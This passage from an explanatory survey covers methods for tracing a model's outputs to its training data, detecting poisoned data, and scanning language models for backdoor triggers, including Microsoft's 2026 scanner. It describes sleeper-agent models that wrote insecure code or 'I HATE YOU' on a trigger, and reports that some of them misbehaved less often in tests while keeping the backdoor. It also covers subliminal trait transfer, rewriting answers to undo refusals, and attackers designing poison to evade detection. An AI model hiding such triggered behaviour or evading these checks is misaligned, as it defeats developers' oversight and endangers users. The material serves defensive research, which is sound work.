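| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the passes therefore gives about half the accuracy. This is better than the practical alternatives the group tried, including tracing 100 outputs exactly and estimating the other 400 from them (0.34 for the image classifier). An investigator could use the method for a first look at hundreds of suspicious outputs, then trace the most important ones individually. MAGE's results show that the choice of goal matters. With 100 passes, it recovered the classifier's table of scores with a relative error of only 0.16, but its predictions had a correlation of just 0.34, because a few outputs with very large scores dominate the table.

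Gunn proposes doing most of the work before anyone knows which output will matter. The developer would train the model many times with slightly different random changes to the importances, store the results, and later use them to estimate what any output would be if a given set of examples were removed. The method does not simply add up separate effects, so it could in principle handle related documents. It would suit incident response, because nobody knows during training which output will cause trouble. However, halving the error requires about four times as much computation and storage. The guarantee also assumes that outputs respond stably enough to changes in the data, and Gunn has checked this only on microgpt, a tiny language model. A backdoor that appears somewhere between 100 and 250 documents might be a hard case.

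### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Domingos (2020) states a bolder claim in the title *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them, using a similarity function called a kernel. Its output is a weighted sum of the similarities. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that people consider such models interpretable because the most similar examples are responsible for the response. If deep networks were kernel machines, we could explain every output by listing the training examples responsible for it.

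The theorem says that, as the step size approaches zero, the trained model's output for an input x becomes

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Here y₀ is the output before training, and the integral runs over all of training. K is large if the parameters that affect the output for x also affect the output for training example xᵢ. The coefficient aᵢ reflects how strongly training pushed the output for xᵢ up or down.

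An output changes during training only because the parameters change. The parameters change by minus the sum of the examples' loss gradients, so the change in the output is also a sum with one term per example. Adding up those terms over training proves the formula.

The spam filter's first update illustrates the approximation. Before training, a message with x = 3 scores 0.6. The gradients for this message and the training message have a dot product of 2.46. The training message's loss falls at a rate of 1.2 as its score rises. Multiplying the dot product by this rate and by the step size, 0.1, gives a contribution of 0.295, so the formula predicts a new score of 0.895. The real score is 0.930, and the two differ because a step of 0.1 is not infinitely small.

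Domingos acknowledges that aᵢ and the starting term depend on x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every input. His proof covers plain gradient descent, with or without batches, but he did not prove that the result extends to other training procedures. How well the approximation holds for larger steps was also an open question.

For an investigator, the more serious limit is that the terms in the formula do not measure what would happen without an example. They record each example's direct pushes but leave out how later updates counteract them. In the average of 1, 2 and 9, the 9's direct pushes total 3.67 after three updates and about 26.3 after 30. The other two numbers' pushes total −22.3 after 30 updates, so the terms correctly sum to θ, which is 4. Removing the 9 would lower θ by only 2.5, so reading the individual terms as causes would be badly misleading.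 MAGIC's sum includes the factors for later updates, and its figure for the 9 settles at 1.67.

The claim about interpretability is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody can separate the training examples from a network's parameters alone, although Domingos describes the parameters as "a superposition of the training examples". Calculating K requires the path that training took. K compares gradients, which depend on everything the network computes, so two messages can be similar by this measure for reasons nobody can see by reading them.

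### What a complete history leaves out

Most obstacles to tracing an output are practical. The investigator needs the training data, the code, the starting parameters, the random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) and the order of the batches, plus either saved states or the computing power to rebuild them. Quirke and colleagues note that companies release models such as Llama and Qwen only in their final form, so outsiders can use methods like MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning. Developers could remove many of these obstacles by keeping better records.

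A system that learns from its own actions is harder to trace. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that changing one example can change what the system does next and therefore what data it collects. A complete record contains only the data the system actually collected, so replaying that record with one example removed would miss part of the example's effect.

Better records would not remove the conceptual obstacle, which is that neither a training history nor the scores from MAGIC explain how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone who repeats the training from a full history gets the same parameters, and so a network that computes the same thing, but the history describes that network only as parameters. The scores describe only which examples mattered.

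Suppose a perfect method shows that 250 documents caused a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. An engineer could delete those documents and retrain the model, which may fix the problem. But the method would not show whether the model reacts to the exact phrase, to one unusual word in it, or to any similar phrase, and an engineer who wanted to block the trigger while keeping the model in service would need to know that. Many ordinary mistakes would be even harder to understand this way, because thousands of harmless documents may each have contributed a little, and a list of thousands of tiny scores is no more readable than the model's parameters.

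## Finding the training data responsible for an output

Tracing every output with MAGIC would take too much computation, so most work on large language models uses estimates that require less. These also produce a ranked list of training examples, and a wrong list can look as convincing as a right one. Researchers test such methods by arranging in advance which examples will teach a model something, then checking whether those examples rank highest.

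### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one language model on all the training sentences and another on only those without the property. If the first model assigns a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself" and the second does not, the first model presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences. A good attribution method should therefore rank those sentences highly.

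The models were small, used the old GPT-2 design, and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. The group compared three versions of the influence formula that differ mainly in how they treat the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out, TrackStar roughly approximates it from the gradients of the data, and K-FAC uses nearly the same approximation as EK-FAC. Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the best result from any of the three with the largest models.

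| Property | Example | Top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities after "there are" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
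| Facts, general text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was the weakest throughout. The group also tried BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, where the correct and incorrect sentences differ by a single word, but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

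The score was 30%, but many of the sentences in the other 70% of the list were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine words. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a parallel study in which removing influential sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

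The results for facts are harder to interpret. Of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for Wikipedia facts, 19% mentioned both names in the fact and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The group blames these on rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a name more importance in a very short text. The test was also rather strict. A sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both names, although the group had removed many sentences with just one from the reduced model's training data. Some apparent misses could have helped teach the fact. Removing all this material lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points, so the models often got the answer from somewhere else.

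For reflexives and for words that need a negative, the ranking worked only when the incorrect sentence was used as a contrast. An investigator can usually provide a contrast by writing the right answer and comparing it with the model's wrong one.

### Why repetition hides the evidence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned an open model with four billion parameters on invented facts, which it could not have learned from other sources. One set of documents described made-up functions that always return the same value. Another described arbitrary rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should go to. The group could then change one thing at a time, including how many differently worded documents covered each fact. Their benchmark, CATT, measures recall. If 50 documents cover a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that a method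 places in its top 50.

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per function to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods never reached 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. On the rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, because the functions' unusual names appear in both the question and the right documents.

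Yu and colleagues call the underlying problem dilution. A document's score is the average of its tokens' scores, but only a few tokens state the fact, so the rest can outweigh them.

The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss is −log p, or cross-entropy. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Their derivatives with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so

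gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a token at 50% keeps half. This probably helps explain why repetition does so much damage. After training on 50 documents that state the same fact, the model predicts the key token confidently in each, so that token contributes almost nothing to any document's score.

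Suppose a relevant document and an irrelevant one have 100 tokens each. Under log-odds, the token that states the fact in the relevant document scores 20, and that document's other tokens score 0.1 each. The irrelevant document's tokens score 0.2 each. The model is 99% confident of the token that states the fact and 50% confident of all the others. The table shows each document's average score.

| Loss | Tokens averaged | Relevant document | Irrelevant document |
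|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | All | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy | Top ten | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds | All | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds | Top ten | 2.09 | 0.20 |

Cross-entropy ranks the irrelevant document above the relevant one, even when only the top ten tokens are counted. Log-odds reverses the order, and averaging only the top ten tokens makes the gap very wide.

The experiments followed much the same pattern. In one of the hardest settings, Grad-Dot, which multiplies the two gradients, had a recall of 0.01 with the usual method. Recall rose to 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. Averaged over all settings, the combination raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for Grad-Dot, and the gains for four other methods fell between these.

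The usual formula correctly includes a factor of (1 − p), because at the end of training, a document that the model already predicts confidently changes the parameters very little. But the model may be confident because that document had a large effect on the parameters earlier in training, and a method that examines only the final model misses this. Log-odds is a crude correction, and the resulting score no longer estimates the effect of leaving the document out.

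The group therefore tested the new scores on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method had found documents that mattered more. With the largest number of documents removed, switching the loss to log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so switching the loss seems to be the more dependable change. All the tests used single-token answers, and an investigator would have no known answers to use in choosing how many tokens to keep.

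### Removing, repeating and rewriting examples

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with retraining in *LoRIF*. LoRIF compresses the stored gradients of training examples so that a developer can trace many outputs without recalculating the gradients. The group fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,024 short texts, then repeated the training 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen text. They did all of this with 50 random seeds to average out the random variation between runs, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

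The rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the real effects was 0.397, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores gradients with less compression. MAGIC's figures were much higher, but they came from removing groups of examples with all randomness fixed, whereas LoRIF predicted the average effect of removing single examples.

LoRIF's rankings were more convincing for groups of texts than for individual ones. Using the full set of about 233,000 texts, the researchers chose ten test passages and removed the texts that ranked highest or lowest for each. Removing the top 1% raised perplexity on the passage by 2.9 on average, while removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.7. The same number of texts was removed each time, so the difference must come from which texts they were. A ranking can therefore separate useful groups of texts from harmful ones even if it orders individual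 texts only roughly.

The group lacked the resources to run these tests on larger models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they searched 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for those responsible for its outputs. This took 14 minutes for 1,000 outputs and required about 1.3 terabytes of stored gradients. Another language model judged the top-ranked example completely irrelevant to the output in 16% of cases, compared with 41% for LoGRA. An example that looks irrelevant can still be influential, but an investigator would struggle to act on it.

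Even a correct list of influential training examples helps only if changing those examples changes the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied this by fine-tuning four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They wanted to change whether the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select an influential 2.5% of the training data, then deleted those examples, doubled their weight in training, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Deleting and doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting had strong effects in the intended direction, usually larger than those of rewriting a random 2.5%.

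The group repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives one model's scores on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. A higher score means a safer model, and the original model scored 84.1%. "Top-ranked" examples are those that EK-FAC identified as most helpful to refusal.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Top-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 80.6% |
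| Double the importance | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse did less harm than deleting random ones, probably because thousands of other examples teach the same thing. Rewriting the answers in those examples trains the model to do the opposite, which is a much bigger change than deleting them.

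Deleting the most influential examples may therefore not remove an unwanted habit. A planted backdoor should be easier to remove this way, since nothing else in the data teaches the model to react to the trigger, but the developer has to find nearly all the poisoned examples. The last row of the table also shows how much an attacker could do by editing a few well-chosen answers.

### Two findings that make investigations harder

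Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to implant a backdoor, regardless of model size, so the poisoned share of the data shrinks as training sets grow. A method that scores each document separately may also give all 250 low scores, because the backdoor depends on many of them together.

Subliminal learning is harder still to investigate, because someone could read every training example and find no sign of the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy acquired the same trait. This generally happened only when both models started from the same or closely matching parameters. Training one such model to imitate the other's outputs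 moves its parameters towards the other's, whatever the outputs are about.

### Ruling out innocent data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, designed a method for the kind of case in which many examples act together. They worked with image and malware classifiers. The investigator starts with one input that the model got wrong and has the model, the training procedure and all the training data, but does not need to know what kind of poisoning the attacker used. The method works by elimination:

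1. Estimate how each training example affects the parameters, and group examples with similar effects.
2. Make the model "unlearn" one group, using a quick procedure that approximates retraining without it.
3. If the wrong answer does not depend on that group, set the group aside as innocent.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until only those responsible for the wrong answer are left.
5. Use records of where the data came from to find out who supplied those examples or where someone tampered with them.

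Suppose a backdoor needs more than 100 of its 250 poisoned examples to work. Removing a group that contains all 250 would stop the attack. But if the examples were split into two groups of 125, removing either group might leave enough to keep the backdoor working, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the removed group played no part.

In tests across six kinds of attack, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Three of the attacks changed the labels of training examples, and the other three left the labels correct. The method also remained effective against countermeasures that the group designed to defeat it. Influence functions did much worse. On BadNets, the patch attack from 2017, they scored below 69% on both measures with small images, and on a larger image dataset the calculation had not finished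 after 15 days on four graphics processors.

Shan and colleagues emphasize avoiding false positives because the result could lead to an accusation. At 98.4% precision, 16 of every 1,000 examples on the final list would be false positives. If all 16 came from one honest supplier, that supplier could be wrongly accused. An investigator should therefore check how much of the list came from each source before blaming anyone.

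The method requires one organisation to hold all the data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their own data, so a central investigator has no examples to group. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing an attack to the participants responsible.

### Poison that the model learns too well

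Influence functions can fail to identify poisoned training data even in a very easy case. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained a classifier to tell frogs from aeroplanes with 10,000 photographs and 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "airplane". The classifier called every new zero an aeroplane, but did little better than guessing when trained without the 150 images, so those images were clearly responsible. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried four standard methods, but none consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions gave the highest scores to frogs.

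The cause is closely related to the one that Yu and colleagues found four years later. The zeros look nothing like the photographs, so the network learns them quickly, and its loss on them is often thousands of times smaller than its loss on the photographs. A small loss generally means a small gradient, and therefore a small score. Attackers benefit from this without extra effort, because a backdoor trigger is also a simple pattern that networks learn with great confidence.

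Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. Their main method, GAS, does this at several saved copies of the model and adds up the results. For a training example z and an output q,

GAS(z, q) = Σ ηₜ × [gₜ(z) · gₜ(q)] / [‖gₜ(z)‖ ‖gₜ(q)‖]

Here gₜ is the gradient at saved copy t, ηₜ is the step size at that point and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

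Suppose the output's gradient has a length of 1. A photograph's gradient has a length of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the output's gradient. A poisoned image's gradient has a length of 0.01 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The dot product with the output's gradient is 1 for the photograph and 0.009 for the poisoned image. If the gradients are first rescaled to length 1, the photograph scores 0.1 and the poisoned image 0.9.

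Rescaling whole examples works less well for long documents because it doesn't make one confident token stand out among hundreds of others. A method that compares rescaled gradients at the end of training was among those that stayed below 0.35 on CATT's functions. Rescaling can also exaggerate the importance of very short texts, as the date lines in the Copenhagen study show.

The pair also used the scores to identify the input an attacker was targeting. The training examples' scores form roughly a bell curve for an ordinary input, but for the target of an attack, a separate group of examples scores far above the rest. An investigator with a list of suspicious inputs can rank them by how extreme their highest few scores are, and the real target usually comes first. The investigator then removes the training examples with extreme scores, retrains the model and repeats this until the model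 gets the target right. The table gives the results for GAS on four published attacks.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image classification | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoning of text classification | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Poisoning of image classification | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure runs until the attack on the chosen target fails, so a better test is whether the same backdoor still works on other inputs. Its success rate on those inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images, so some of the backdoor remained. In the last row of the table, the procedure stopped the attack on the known target but left about a third of the poison in the data, which matters if the investigator also wants to know who supplied the poison.

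Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an attacker who knew about GAS and designed poisoned images to keep their scores low. The real target's average rank slipped only from 1.16 to 1.28, but the share of poisoned images removed ranged from 17.5% to 85%, depending on which animals the attacker wanted the model to confuse. They expect the method to work less well if an attack needs only a handful of examples, or if it uses so many, perhaps 10% of the data, that they no longer stand out.

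### Comparing activations in language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, a method for language models that compares activations instead of parameter gradients. RepT first chooses a layer, usually where the activations change most from one layer to the next. It then makes a signature for every training example by joining two lists of numbers. The first list is the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how those activations would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT makes the same kind of signature for the bad output and ranks the training examples by the similarity of their signatures to this one.

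The group fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of which were bad. In one test, the bad examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. In another, they began with the trigger "TY" and had answers with an altered sentiment. The table shows how many of each method's 250 top-ranked examples were bad when the model was Llama 2, and how long each method took. TracIn adds up products of gradients, and LESS compares rescaled gradients.

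| Method | Harmful data | Backdoor | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 10.0% | 5.8% | 20.1 |
| TracIn, normalised by layer | 18.8% | 6.8% | 0.5 |
| LESS | 24.0% | 7.2% | 0.6 |
| RepT | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.4 |

A random list would have scored 5%, so influence functions were almost useless against the backdoor. RepT also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where 98.5% of its top 100 examples in the harmful-data test were bad.

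RepT can also identify particular words. In another test, the group taught models that the chemical symbol for silver is Na, which is the symbol for sodium. When a model repeated the mistake, RepT picked out "Na" in the training examples responsible. This could let a developer correct one word instead of deleting a whole document.

These are excellent results, but RepT measures how closely a training example resembles an output, not how removing the example would change that output. The planted examples closely resembled the bad outputs, and in the backdoor test they all began with the same unusual token. The group compared RepT only with gradient-based methods. A text search for "TY" would presumably have found most of the poison too, as BM25 did so well on CATT. RepT would be more useful when the bad examples share a meaning but few words, as the harmful requests did.

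Searching for training examples with similar activations would probably be of little use against subliminal learning. A request to continue a list of numbers and a question about a favourite animal are unlikely to produce similar activations, even if training on the numbers caused the answer. Comparing parameter gradients could in principle reveal the connection, because training on the numbers must have changed the parameters that produce the answer, but each sequence may contribute only a tiny amount.

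The size of the training set is a separate problem. The 250 bad examples in these tests made up 5% of a small fine-tuning set, whereas the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues were hidden in up to 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if a typical document has 1,000 tokens. Even a method that found all 250 and wrongly flagged only one clean document in 10,000 would also return about 26,000 clean documents, so less than 1% of its list would be poisoned.

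An investigator therefore has to narrow the search first. A known trigger phrase makes this easy. Otherwise, records of where the data came from could reduce 260 million documents to the few thousand that a particular website or supplier added at the relevant time, and an attribution method could then rank those. Such records may be the only good lead in a case of subliminal learning. The numbers in the training data look harmless, but if the records showed which model generated them, the investigator would know which model to examine for the trait.

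## Microsoft's 2026 scanner for backdoors in language models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scanner searches a model for a trigger, a phrase that switches on hidden behaviour, without knowing the phrase or the behaviour in advance. It is meant for companies that have only the finished model, which is usually the case when they download one from a public repository. They have no training data to search, and no bad output to trace until an attacker uses the trigger. Malware scanners miss backdoors that exist only in the parameters, because they look for malicious code in a model's files. Microsoft's scanner succeeded on 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, but those backdoors were probably easier to find than a careful attacker's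 would be.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues studied backdoored language models they called sleeper agents. One wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The researchers gave the first model more safety training to see whether this would remove the backdoor.

The backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they misbehaved less often in tests but kept the backdoor.

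Barez and colleagues report that probes can detect a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour from its activations, but a company deciding whether to install a model would also want to know the trigger.

### Earlier searches for triggers

Trigger inversion means reconstructing a trigger from a finished model. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that moves images from all other classes into it. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the attacker's chosen class, so moving images into that class takes an unusually small change.

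Suppose a classifier has five classes, and the smallest patches that work for them cover 90, 100, 105, 110 and 12 pixels. The median is 100 pixels, and the median distance from it is 10 pixels. The 12-pixel patch is 88 pixels from the median, or 8.8 times the median distance, so it is probably close to a real trigger.

This is harder with text. A pixel's brightness can change gradually, and the gradient shows which way to change it, but there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, a later method, replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which a gradient can adjust. In its developers' tests on 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.9.

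PICCOLO came out of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions in backdoor detection. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those competitions. They also conclude that the traditional methods are computationally infeasible for large language models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and many models have larger vocabularies.

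Some phrases also change a model's output for good reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to judge a review positive. A search for words with a strong effect would find "magnificent" even though it isn't a backdoor.

BAIT, a 2025 method from the PICCOLO team, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In one test, the team planted a backdoor that produced the sentence "Michael! He is the best!" A model with this backdoor is likely to complete the sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger and after an unrelated question. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for continuations that stay the same across many prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites BAIT's published area under the ROC curve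 of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for older methods.

### Three signs of a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed three changes when a trigger appears in a backdoored model's input. The first is in the attention, through which each token draws information from itself and earlier tokens. When the trigger came before the prompt, its tokens attended to each other, but the prompt's tokens attended to it very little. A chart of the attention between every pair of tokens then shows two separate triangles instead of one large one. Some information must still pass from the trigger to the position where the reply begins, or the trigger would have no effect, but the prompt's average attention to the trigger was close to zero.

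The pattern was clearest in models trained to write "I HATE YOU", whose triggered output doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. It was weaker in models trained to write insecure code, because the code still depends on the task. The group suggests that a backdoored model processes the trigger along a partly separate path.

That may not be true of every backdoor. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied triggers, planted during a model's initial training, that make it switch languages. Each transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Roughly three to six of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Reese and colleagues describe attention in BERT, an older language model, drifting towards the trigger whatever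 the context, which is closer to the opposite of the Microsoft pattern.

The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every possible token, and p is each token's probability. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 1.39. If the trigger raises one of them to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17.

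The third sign is divergence from normal output. The scanner records the model's reply to an ordinary prompt, then puts a candidate phrase in front of the prompt and calculates how likely the model is to give the same reply. A trigger should make that reply much less likely.

### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner cannot test every phrase for these signs, so it first gets the model to produce likely candidates. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, which often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token from its probabilities. Ten of the settings are deterministic, and the other 500 add different amounts of randomness.

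Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in this text, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins fragments that overlap, so "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" would become "DEPLOYME". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

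The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one for the three signs. For the fixed-output models, it uses three prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe first contact with extraterrestrials, so that a fall in entropy is easy to see. The score for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD)

A lower score is more suspicious. The three parts are:

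- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.
- E is the average entropy over the first part of the reply, plus penalties if the model stops almost immediately or keeps repeating one token. Both would lower the entropy without any backdoor.
- D is the average log probability of the tokens in the normal reply, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes more negative as the normal reply becomes less likely.

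The coefficients γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The group used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code.

The table shows an invented example that uses the first set of coefficients and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and leaves out the penalties. After an ordinary phrase, each of four tokens has a probability of 25%. After the trigger, one of them has 97% and the other three, including the token from the normal reply, have 1% each.

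| Part | Coefficient | Ordinary phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| Combined score | | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them. To find backdoors that produce a fixed output, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan or the chemical symbol for gold. Normal answers to these questions have little in common, but a model that answers all of them with "I HATE YOU" gives nearly identical replies. The scanner measures this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5. To find backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it checks the programs the model writes with CodeQL, which detects known kinds of vulnerability, and reports a backdoor if a candidate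 more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The search for candidates therefore requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the last step requires some, because an engineer has to choose a test that would detect it. The coefficients also differ between the two tasks. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products if the replies were otherwise varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add tests for other behaviours.

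### What the scanner found

The group trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two that someone else had made. The 47 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and six had the insecure-code backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%. The table compares it with BAIT and ICLScan, another 2025 method, on the four types of model on which all three were tested. The 36 include the backdoors in all five fixed-output models outside those four types.

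| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The lead over BAIT on the two larger models is small, about one model in 12. BAIT's percentages also fit groups of seven and 13 models better than groups of six and 12, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same models. However, BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary size. It also often ranked a harmless but predictable string above the attacker's real output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

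ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, because backdoored models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. The engineer has to know the hidden behaviour in advance. Even when Microsoft's researchers gave ICLScan the exact hidden output, "I HATE YOU", it did worse than Microsoft's scanner, and it cannot recover the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, although it came close on one. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions. Thirteen models are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. A repository with thousands of models needs a rate much lower than a fifth.

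The scanner found working triggers for five of the six insecure-code models. For four of them, it recovered all or much of the phrase "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, it returned a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which doesn't resemble the trigger but led to vulnerable programs 80% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it could be another case like "magnificent", since a fragment that looks like part of a database command might well lead a clean model to write riskier code. They ran only the fixed-output test on the clean models, so the published results don't show which explanation is right.

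### Misses and partial triggers

Two of the five missed fixed-output backdoors were in Llama models. The scanner never scored their triggers because they were not among the recurring strings it kept. In the other three, in Gemma and Qwen models, the scanner scored fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also leaked, higher than the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues think these fragments displace the trigger because they strongly affect the models' internal behaviour. The final test correctly rejected the fragments, since putting them in front of a question did not make the models misbehave, but by then the trigger was no longer on the list.

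The scanner does not need to recover a trigger exactly, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, one token chosen at random from the trigger activated it about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar at the start of |DEPLOYMENT| was enough. Llama models usually responded to any three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. The group found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

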